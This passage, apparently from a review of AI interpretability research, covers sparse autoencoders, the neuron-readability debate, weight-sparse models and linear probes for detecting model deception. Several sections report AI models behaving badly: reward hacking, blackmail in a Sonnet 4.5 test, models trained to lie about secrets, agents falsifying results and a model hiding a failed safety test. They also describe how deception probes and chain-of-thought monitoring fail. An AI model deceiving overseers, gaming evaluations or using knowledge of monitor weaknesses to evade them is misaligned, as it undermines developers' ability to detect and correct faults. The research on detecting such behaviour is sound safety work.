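Later work by other groups shows that the best method can depend on the job. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than searches for keywords or similar text. Developers should probably use the classifier if they have good labels, and might try the neurons if they don't. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored. Goodfire, which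 employs Cammarata, is optimistic about understanding whole networks but still uses simple detectors for current problems.

Cost is another reason to prefer simple methods. Nanda points out that a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini doubles the budget Google needs for it. Probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses the model, while a much better check that was too expensive for that would probably run on only a few samples.

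### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after Google DeepMind announced its change, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own move towards near-term safety work. Lindsey, whose steering project had been Google DeepMind's main example, attributed the move more to new demands on the team than to disappointment in its earlier research.

He wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to understand misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and real use, and to predict how training will affect future models. He also worried that reading models' outputs and written reasoning would become less effective. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings make it more urgent to develop monitors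 that read activations directly.

After Anthropic's break-ins, investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" when they acted and which parts of the situation had influenced them. A tool that explains only a small part of a model can help with such an investigation because the investigators already know which episode to examine. Scanning a model before release is harder because the problem hasn't shown itself yet.

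This does not amount to a retraction of Amodei's forecast, which was about the whole field, not one team's priorities. The team is also still doing basic research on how models think and generalise. But two prominent interpretability teams now prioritise practical work on current models over complete understanding, one mainly because progress was disappointing, the other mainly because the need was urgent.

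### The case for aiming higher

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argued in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should still try to understand neural networks fully. He described this as his personal opinion.

Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values each time it runs. A programmer can learn a lot this way, but each run reveals little and the overall picture may be misleading. A proper debugger shows what is happening inside the program, and the programmer may suddenly discover that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this kind of understanding is particularly valuable when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example that a model is honest or that it is scheming.

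He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Developers have a better chance of predicting when a safety method will fail if they know why it works, and not just that it has worked so far. Otherwise they may find out too late. Gao says many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough.

This is a serious problem for Google DeepMind's approach because its stand-in tasks have to use today's models. Researchers can also get better at a stand-in task without getting closer to solving the real problem. Nanda and colleagues describe a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. They recommend repeatedly trying to break the task and replacing it when progress on it no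 longer reflects progress toward the real goal.

They also argue that a stand-in task can itself test understanding. Researchers who think they know why a model is deceptive can predict which small change to the prompt would stop the deception, and then try it. Because the prediction can fail, it is better evidence than a plausible story about a feature. It still tests understanding of only one behaviour, so it only partly addresses Gao's worry about the next generation of models.

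Other critics object to asking for a practical payoff in advance. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which research on how models work later led to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network was using, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. These cases show that understanding can be useful in unexpected ways, but they concern better performance and control, and none required complete understanding of a network.

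The history of the Sonnet 4.5 project gives the critics some better evidence. According to Nanda and colleagues, the project began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds measurable tasks helpful for checking a result, but not especially helpful for finding one. Several steering patterns stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it blackmail people more often, so a team that only tried to reduce those mentions might have stopped too early.

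Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. As a compromise, they explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a concrete test of what they have found. They make an exception for Lindsey's team because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which have more left to discover.

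Another argument for ambitious research starts from Amodei's warning that developers who act on a check's readings may get models that only look sound. A commenter on Gao's essay argued that this problem limits how useful partial methods can be, and that deeper understanding might raise the limit by letting developers find and correct the cause of a fault. But even a very good scan would have a version of this weakness.

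Gao also argues that ambitious research has ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can write an explanation of when a feature activates, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see how much worse the model performs. On the strictest measures researchers have devised, every existing method scores exactly zero. These scores leave plenty of room to measure improvement, but they also show how far away full understanding was at the end of 2025.

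Another commenter doubted that the goal makes sense. A model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and answering even one question about it with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for good but incomplete explanations, their goal is much closer to what Nanda wants.

Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible but argues that the potential benefits justify the attempt. He proposes starting with small models. He thinks that with better measures, researchers could produce a fully interpretable counterpart of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, and use what they learned to move on to GPT-2.

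## Whether a whole network can be taken apart into readable pieces

A scan that finds every serious fault in a model seems to need a complete list of the model's parts, because a tendency to deceive could be in a part the list leaves out. Researchers have tried treating the model's own neurons as the parts, and have also tried features that a separate tool extracts from its activations. Most of them gave up on neurons in the early 2020s. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped persuade them to do so, argued that this was a mistake.

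### Five concepts in two neurons

The simplest way to list a network's parts is to show it many inputs, record which ones make each neuron fire, and look for what those inputs have in common. *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, a 2020 essay, did this with an image model and found that many neurons made sense, but concluded that some would not, however seriously someone studied them. The best-known exception fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

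Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemanticity. People often use the two words interchangeably, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is a hypothesis about how networks store concepts.

Suppose a network has only two neurons. If each stands for one concept, the network can store two. It can store five by giving each concept its own combination of the two activations, spaced evenly around a circle:

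| Concept | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| apple | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| dog | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| rain | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Texas | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| heart | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later part of the network identifies which concept is present by multiplying the current activations by each concept's row and adding up the results to get a score. If "dog" is active, its row scores 1 and no other row scores above 0.31, so "dog" is easy to identify. But someone who studied only neuron A would see it fire for apples, dogs and hearts, and would find no pattern.

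The arrangement fails when "dog" and "heart" are active together, because their rows add up to (0.62, 0), which looks like a weak "apple". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same confusion in a similar example. Superposition therefore helps a network only if most concepts rarely occur together. Real models have thousands of dimensions instead of two, enough for a huge number of directions that barely interfere with one another.

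### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts overlap like this, researchers have to separate them before they can list them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to do so. It takes a model's activations **x** and gives each feature on a long learned list a strength *f*, which is zero for nearly all of them. It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up each feature's direction **d**, multiplied by its strength:

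**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Here **b** is a constant. Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to minimise

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time. The number λ sets the balance between them. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activations perfectly from features nobody can interpret, but if the penalty were too large, it would leave out much of what the model computes.

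This formula has no term for meaning, so the shortest description of the activations may not be the one the model uses, though researchers hope it is. In the two-neuron example, "dog" and "heart" at full strength rebuild (0.62, 0) exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. "Apple" at a strength of 0.62 does the same with a penalty of only 0.62λ, so training favours "apple", which is the wrong answer.

David Chanin and colleagues found a related fault in real autoencoders in 2024. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S failed to fire on "short", because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed that information. This happens because training favors using fewer active features. A feature for deception could have similar gaps, and researchers would miss them if they looked only at the texts where it fired.

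### What the autoencoders missed

The method's main success came in May 2024, when Anthropic applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet. TIME's *Artificial Intelligence Is a 'Black Box.' Maybe Not For Long* describes a feature for unsafe code. Claude wrote code with a security hole when the researchers stimulated this feature, and harmless code when they suppressed it. They also found features for bias, fraud and manipulation. Amodei told TIME that the field was starting to make progress towards an X-ray or MRI of a model, a year before he gave a timeline for one.

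Researchers had identified only a small share of the model's concepts. Amodei's figures imply about 3 percent, which is generous. Anthropic reported that about 65 percent of the 34 million features in its largest autoencoder never fired in a sample of 10 million word-pieces. If those don't count, the share falls to about 1 percent. Claude could also name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them.

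A feature for a rare concept is hard to find because the concept seldom appears in the autoencoder's training data, so learning a feature for it does little to reduce the training loss. This is a problem for a scan because a plan to deceive the developers might be among the rarest things a model represents.

The autoencoders miss some information that affects the model's performance. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructed activations in place of the real ones. GPT-4 then performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The information it had lost was in the reconstruction error, which nobody had labeled.

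The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained autoencoders on the same data from the same model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The autoencoders shared about 30 percent of their features. If the features were simply the model's parts, the overlap should be much larger. Other researchers found that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, often scored about the same on common summary metrics as autoencoders trained on real models.

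Simpler methods often did as well as sparse autoencoders or better. On *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, even simple baselines beat them at steering language models. Google DeepMind's team ran a more practical test in March 2025, trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that were not in the training examples. A linear probe on the raw activations did almost perfectly. Probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team then cut back its basic research on autoencoders.

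Despite this result, developers looking for unknown faults still need something like an autoencoder, which can find features that nobody thought of. A probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for and collect examples of it. But the result does count against the idea that autoencoders recover the model's real concepts. If they did, the feature for harmful intent should have detected it at least as well as a direction that researchers fitted to a limited set of examples.

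A model may not have a definite number of features. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes concepts as regions inside larger regions rather than as separate items. The days of the week, for example, sit inside calendar time. He thinks the shape of each region also carries meaning. An autoencoder might divide the week into seven features, or into one for weekdays and one for weekends. Neither list would be wrong, but both would leave out the fact that Tuesday comes after Monday. On this view, researchers could complete a list of features and still miss much of how the model works.

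### From parts to circuits

A list of parts also doesn't explain what a model does with them. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, wrote in a note for the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that he would once have ranked superposition as the field's most important problem, and turning readable pieces into an understanding of the whole model as the second. He thought researchers had made very significant progress on superposition.

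*Circuit tracing* is the main attempt at the second. Researchers start with one prompt and one answer, such as "Austin" in the Dallas example. They replace the model's neurons with a stand-in built from readable features that computes roughly the same thing, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Then they delete the weak links, which leaves a diagram small enough to read. Because the diagram describes the stand-in, they test it by suppressing one of its features in the real model and checking whether the answer changes as expected.

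Anthropic's work from March 2025 shows why tracing a model's computation would be valuable in a scan. When asked to add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it ended in 5. But when asked how it had got 95, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. The tracing showed that Claude's account of its own reasoning was false, though not deceptive.

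But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples came from those successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams captured only a fraction of the computation. A prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours to analyse. The method also took as given the model's *attention*, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, so it could show what Claude did with the information about Dallas but not why attention moved that information.

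AI agents can do much of the labour, but each trace would still cover only one answer. Success on a quarter of the tested prompts doesn't mean that researchers can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour, because the prompts were short and chosen by people, and another prompt may use a path that no earlier diagram contained. To infer a persistent tendency from traced circuits, researchers would have to show that the same circuit drives the behaviour across many situations and that no other circuit can produce it.

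### Cammarata's case that the parts were readable all along

Cammarata thinks the field was wrong to give up on neurons. In an essay of 15 October 2026, he proposes as a working hypothesis that networks mostly group related things together, and that neurons look like random mixtures when researchers have poor tools, a badly designed network or the wrong idea of what a concept is.

He went back to the cat-and-car neuron and noticed that it detects V shapes. A cat's face has one, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. The neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables but, as Hindustan Times reports, not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

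A clever person can find something in common between almost any two objects, so the explanation alone proves little. It is more convincing because it also predicts responses to other objects, and pool tables are not an obvious guess for a neuron that responds to cats. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates how the mistake could arise with someone who has never heard of entropy studying a neuron that tracks it. The neuron responds when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the observer, who lacks the concept that connects the two, calls it polysemantic.

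Cammarata calls the main source of apparent mixtures *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, extends to related patterns, and then extends from those to others. One neuron in a language model learned to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the first and last would think them unrelated. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded text and on some Bengali. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reproduces long extracts from the essay, including Cammarata's finding that the encoded strings were also "pr" words once he decoded them.

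The two theories make different predictions about small networks. If superposition is right, a network that runs out of neurons should start to use the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image model, with the same size and data but modern improvements to its design. In the last layer, where he had previously found almost no interpretable neurons, 99 to 100 percent were now easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The large ones had neurons for particular cars. The small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, but they did not mix cars with something unrelated.

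This is his best evidence, although it comes from a type of network much simpler than a language model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports contrary evidence from another image model, AlexNet, where statistical combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand than single neurons did. Cammarata could attribute this result to AlexNet's old design, which dates from 2012.

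#### The language-model figures

For language models, Cammarata counts *neuron poles*. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, and the two signs push the model in opposite directions. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

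Counting poles makes the result look somewhat better than counting neurons would, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. The unexplained remainder is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if the audited sample is typical, 2 to 4 percent means roughly 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained poles.

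The most quoted comparison concerns GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret 1.7 percent of them. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that chance would move the figure by only about four percentage points either way, but the comparison is flawed because the two figures measure different things.

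The 2023 project had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's activations. A neuron counted only if the predictions closely matched the real activations. The new figure is the share of neurons with one main meaning. A neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to steam engines could have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. The model changed as well as the test, and thezvi also warns against treating the move from 1.7 percent to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement. Better tools surely explain some of the increase, but nobody can say how much until someone applies the same test to both sets of explanations.

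#### The technical paper and the first check on it

The technical paper Cammarata promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many groups of neurons called experts and sends each word-piece to only a few of them.

They first tested whether most of a neuron's activity matters. For every word-piece, they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They then traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, and found that most neurons have either a single role or one dominant role. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

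Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that could be undone.
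- Agents used the description to write texts that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word-pieces.

These tests are much better than asking whether a description sounds right, and the third is especially hard to pass by luck, but they still fall some way short of what a scan needs. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the predictions are wrong 5 percent of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Out of 100,000 passages, the description would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995. It is also easier to distinguish text that strongly activates a neuron from random text than from text on a closely related subject.

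The 2.9 percent figure has a similar weakness because it is an average. If the loss normally averages 2 per word-piece, a 2.9 percent rise adds a total of 580 over 10,000 word-pieces. A single deceptive answer might depend entirely on weak activations, and removing them might change the loss by 10 on a few word-pieces, which would barely affect the average.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an outside group, tests the first of these findings on a larger set of 23 open models. It measures the share of neurons each model has to keep to stay within the same 2.9 percent. The share falls as models grow, which supports Goodfire's finding. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has far more neurons, so the number needed for each word-piece rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

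inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire's count left out a group of neurons that is always on. With those included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent neatness came from the way the model sorts text among its experts, though this may not be true of the one Goodfire tested. A test of the 90 percent claim itself is still to come.

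Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, give Cammarata more support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the model's running total as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John". It would look like a random mixture if one considered only what makes it fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread out and still be readable.

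Even so, superposition remains. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all write to a running total with only 1,600 entries, so their contributions have to overlap even if every neuron has one clean meaning. *Signal in the Noise* reports that seemingly unrelated features interfere with each other in similar ways in different models. Researchers worked out such patterns from two small models and used them to shift the behaviour of much larger ones, including Llama 3.1 70B, without access to the larger models' internals. These recurring patterns fit Cammarata's view that the mixing isn't arbitrary. They also mean that a description of each part's main job can miss a side effect that an attacker could use.

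### What readable neurons would leave unexplained

According to thezvi, some OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability called the essay a historic moment, while an observer noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, mostly thought it was fine. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda, another interpretability researcher, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the example neurons still look polysemantic.

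Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on what one counts, such as how weak an activation to include. He doesn't think this choice matters much, and cares more about why different things share a neuron. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn. But a developer who relies on a neuron as a warning sign in a safety test needs to know about its weak activations and the secondary things it responds to, because those are where it will behave unexpectedly.

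Nanda's other objection, that harmless neurons could combine into a harmful plan, would apply even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. The 286,000 neurons involved in a single word-piece form about 41 billion pairs, not counting larger groups or how a plan develops over many steps. Most pairs won't interact in any way that matters, and inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can account for the model's behaviour. Researchers still have to find the combinations that matter.

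Cammarata expects this to get easier as the work proceeds, as in a crossword, where each solved clue narrows down the others. He also thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people worry about. "Deception" is a human word, and deceptive behaviour in a model is probably made up of smaller pieces that nobody would know to search for. If he is right, the best way to build a deception detector is to map the whole network first and then measure deception. He suggests that such mapping might be most of what the field needs, but calls this highly speculative.

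The crossword comparison assumes that the clues already solved resemble the ones that are left. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong contributor testingthewaters asks what text Goodfire used, since the purpose of interpretability is to predict what a model will do in situations nobody has seen. The contributor suggests trying jailbreaks, gibberish, strange strings known to disrupt models, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. A neuron's description might be accurate on ordinary web pages but fail on the input that triggers a hidden fault. Testing explanations on these unusual inputs is probably the most useful next experiment, and it isn't very difficult.

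Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has expressed a more basic doubt. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* quotes an October 2024 talk in which he said that, for fundamental reasons, he didn't think people would ever manage to interpret what happens inside neural networks, though they might get some interesting clues. He doesn't explain those reasons in the quoted remark, which came two years before Cammarata's essay and so isn't a reply to it. The newer results count somewhat against his view, since describing most neurons well enough to predict them is more than a few clues. They don't refute it, because he was talking about the whole computation.

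### Training models to be readable

Bengio hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers through a process people can break down into interpretable parts. Developers might get closer to this by training models differently, so that they are easier to take apart afterwards.

Gao's team at OpenAI tried a version of this in November 2025, in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. In an ordinary model, nearly every neuron is connected to every channel it could read from or write to. The researchers forced almost all of the weights to zero during training, leaving about 1 in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which pushed training toward keeping unrelated computations separate.

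The researchers tested small models on simple Python tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one model, one neuron detected the quotation mark and another recorded whether it was single or double. An attention step then copied the type to the end of the text. The model still did the task when the researchers deleted everything else, and it failed when they deleted only these few connections. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

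This is the right kind of result for a scan, because the explanation covers everything the model needs for the task and the researchers can check that it does. But the tasks were very simple, and the researchers could only partly explain the circuits behind more complicated behaviour.

The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips are bad at skipping zeros. A company that spent its whole budget on a sparse model would get about the same ability as from an ordinary model costing at most 1 percent as much. Few companies would accept that while their competitors didn't, and if nobody used the readable models, building them wouldn't make the models in use safer.

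Gao's team has tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two models' activations. Researchers could then find a circuit in the readable sparse model and make the matching change in the ordinary one. In early experiments, this worked for some simple behaviours. But the readable model is again a stand-in, so a fault in the ordinary model that the connections fail to translate would not show up in it.

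## Whether a tendency to deceive or seek power can be measured

A developer may be able to find one dangerous tendency in a model without understanding the whole network. If the model's activations differ consistently whenever it deceives someone, a linear probe could detect the difference. But researchers first have to decide what the probe should respond to.

### What counts as deception

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, say that a model lies when it makes a statement it believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on *strategic deception*, which they define as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Lying in this sense depends only on what the model believes, while strategic deception also depends on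 what it is trying to do. A model can do either without the other:

| What the model does | Is it lying? | Is it strategically deceiving anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Names Toronto as the capital of France because the user asked for a wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Names Toronto because it has the fact wrong | No | No |
| Says the sky is green after training has made it believe so | No | No |
| Plays a liar in a story | Disputed | No, if the reader knows it is fiction |
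| Gives wrong answers to anyone called Alice, as its training taught it to | Unclear | Probably not |
| Leaves a failed safety test out of a report so that its developer will release it | No | Yes |

Researchers disagree most about role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count the claims a model makes while playing a flat-earther as lies, because they contradict what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user sees the same falsehood whatever the model's reason for writing it. To find out what the ordinary assistant believes, they asked it each question five times and kept only the questions it answered correctly.

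Smith and colleagues compare behaviour like the wrong answers for Alice to an opossum playing dead. The opossum fools predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. Researchers can tell a reflex from a bluff in a model by changing what the other party seems to believe and checking whether the model adapts.

Definitions of lying also differ on whether the model must know its statement is false when it makes it. Wang and colleagues don't require this, so under their definition a model that is temporarily confused about something it normally knows is still lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, does require it. This narrower definition suits a probe better, since a probe can't detect knowledge that plays no part in the activations it reads.

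A model can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by leaving out a failed safety test. A detector of known falsehoods could therefore miss some strategic deceivers, although Smith and colleagues suggest it would catch them all. Developers could partly fix this by asking the model a direct question, such as whether any tests failed, and applying the detector to its answer, but they would have to think of the right question.

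### How a deception probe works

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research built a deception probe that many later studies have used as their starting point. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each of a set of true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Because the statement was the same both times, the probe could not succeed by learning which subjects go with lying.

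While the model processed each statement, the researchers recorded its activations at one layer, leaving out the last few word-pieces. They then looked for a direction **w** and a constant *b* that would separate the two sets of recordings. For a list of activations **h**, the probe's score is

*s* = **w** · **h** + *b*

The dot means multiplying each number in **w** by the matching number in **h** and adding up the results. Suppose a model has only three activations and training gives **w** = (2, −1, 1) and *b* = −1. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) then score 1.4 − 0.1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.6, and activations of (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) score −0.8. Training adjusts **w** and *b* to bring the estimated probability of deception, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), as close as possible to 1 for the dishonest examples and 0 for the honest ones.

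To judge a whole answer, the researchers average the scores of its word-pieces and compare the average with a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests, where the model has no reason to lie, score above it.

One test used stories in which a character has a reason to deceive somebody. The probe caught 96 percent of the deceptive answers, and its AUROC was 0.964. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

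When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match the detection rate only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold using individual word-pieces instead of whole answers. With this corrected, the detection rate was 73.2 percent. That is still useful, but the difference shows how much a detection rate can depend on a small choice. Goldowsky-Dill's team had also warned that detection rates could change a lot with the choice of layer.

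### What happened with other models and other lies

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried the same method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The AUROC was only 0.696, and reading just the last word-piece of each answer raised it to 0.816 at best. For five kinds of dishonest behaviour, they also tried the much simpler method of showing the model its own transcripts and asking whether they contained anything false. This scored 0.82 on average, better than their probes. A model determined to deceive could lie about the transcripts too, but a probe should at least be able to do better than asking.

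Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 honest and dishonest answers from four open models, tests probes on a wider range of lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that on most of the benchmark's datasets, probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions did little better than chance at the 1 percent threshold. In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can in fact answer. There, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Reading a deeper layer fixed the ranking, but the probe still flagged none of the lies.

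#### What the probes had learned instead

A probe can learn any difference between its honest and dishonest examples, and von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes had learned the wrong one. They had three models play 15 characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the characters' false answers along with true answers from the ordinary assistant. Most existing probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but the two sets came after different instructions, so a probe could have been recognising the instructions.

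The researchers then placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. The score for one version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. In another test, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is incorrect but in the requested format. Nearly every existing probe rated "[11]" as more truthful. Models usually tell the truth and follow instructions at the same time, and the probes seem to have failed to distinguish between the two.

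This is partly a problem with the training examples, which researchers can improve. The team trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded a wrong answer. When both answers followed the same instruction, it scored 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on all three models. It also got perfect scores on the tests for confusions like the one above, but this is less impressive because the researchers had designed its training to remove those confusions.

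*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar failure and repair. Changes in writing style reduced the performance of probes on the largest Gemma 3 model to chance, but probes trained on varied styles scored 0.983 on styles absent from their training data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models were small and the researchers had told them to lie, but the result suggests that at least some lies have something in common inside a model.

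#### More capable models, and models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues ran the largest comparison, on 31 open models with up to about a trillion parameters. They measured *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. When models were instructed to lie, detection tended to be better on the more capable ones. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.91 on GLM 5.1 and 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, two of the most capable models in the comparison.

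They then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One set had information about the user's gender but denied it when asked. The probe's median score fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Its AUROC was still 0.75, so it ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold no longer separated the two. A second probe, which read the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

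The two probes failed for different reasons. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did just as badly on an ordinary model instructed to hide the user's gender, so this kind of lie was enough to make it fail. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version but did much worse when the secret came from training. The second failure matters for a scan, which would have to find tendencies that come from training.

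A language model that read the chains of thought did much better, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the secret, which gave this model an advantage.

There is less evidence about closed frontier models, because outsiders can't read their activations. *AgentDecept* (2026) offers a partial workaround. It ran records of Gemini agents at work through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead. The probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the runs with falsification when it flagged 2 percent of neutral steps, and 18.9 percent when it flagged 1 percent.

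These figures are compatible because AUROC compares lies with all the honest material, most of which is easy to distinguish from lies, while a strict threshold has to exclude even the most suspicious-looking honest material. The experiment shows only that the text contained signs of falsification that another model registered, not what was happening inside Gemini.

### The shortage of confirmed examples

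To measure a detection rate, researchers need examples that they know are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that there aren't enough good ones, and that this is the main obstacle to progress.

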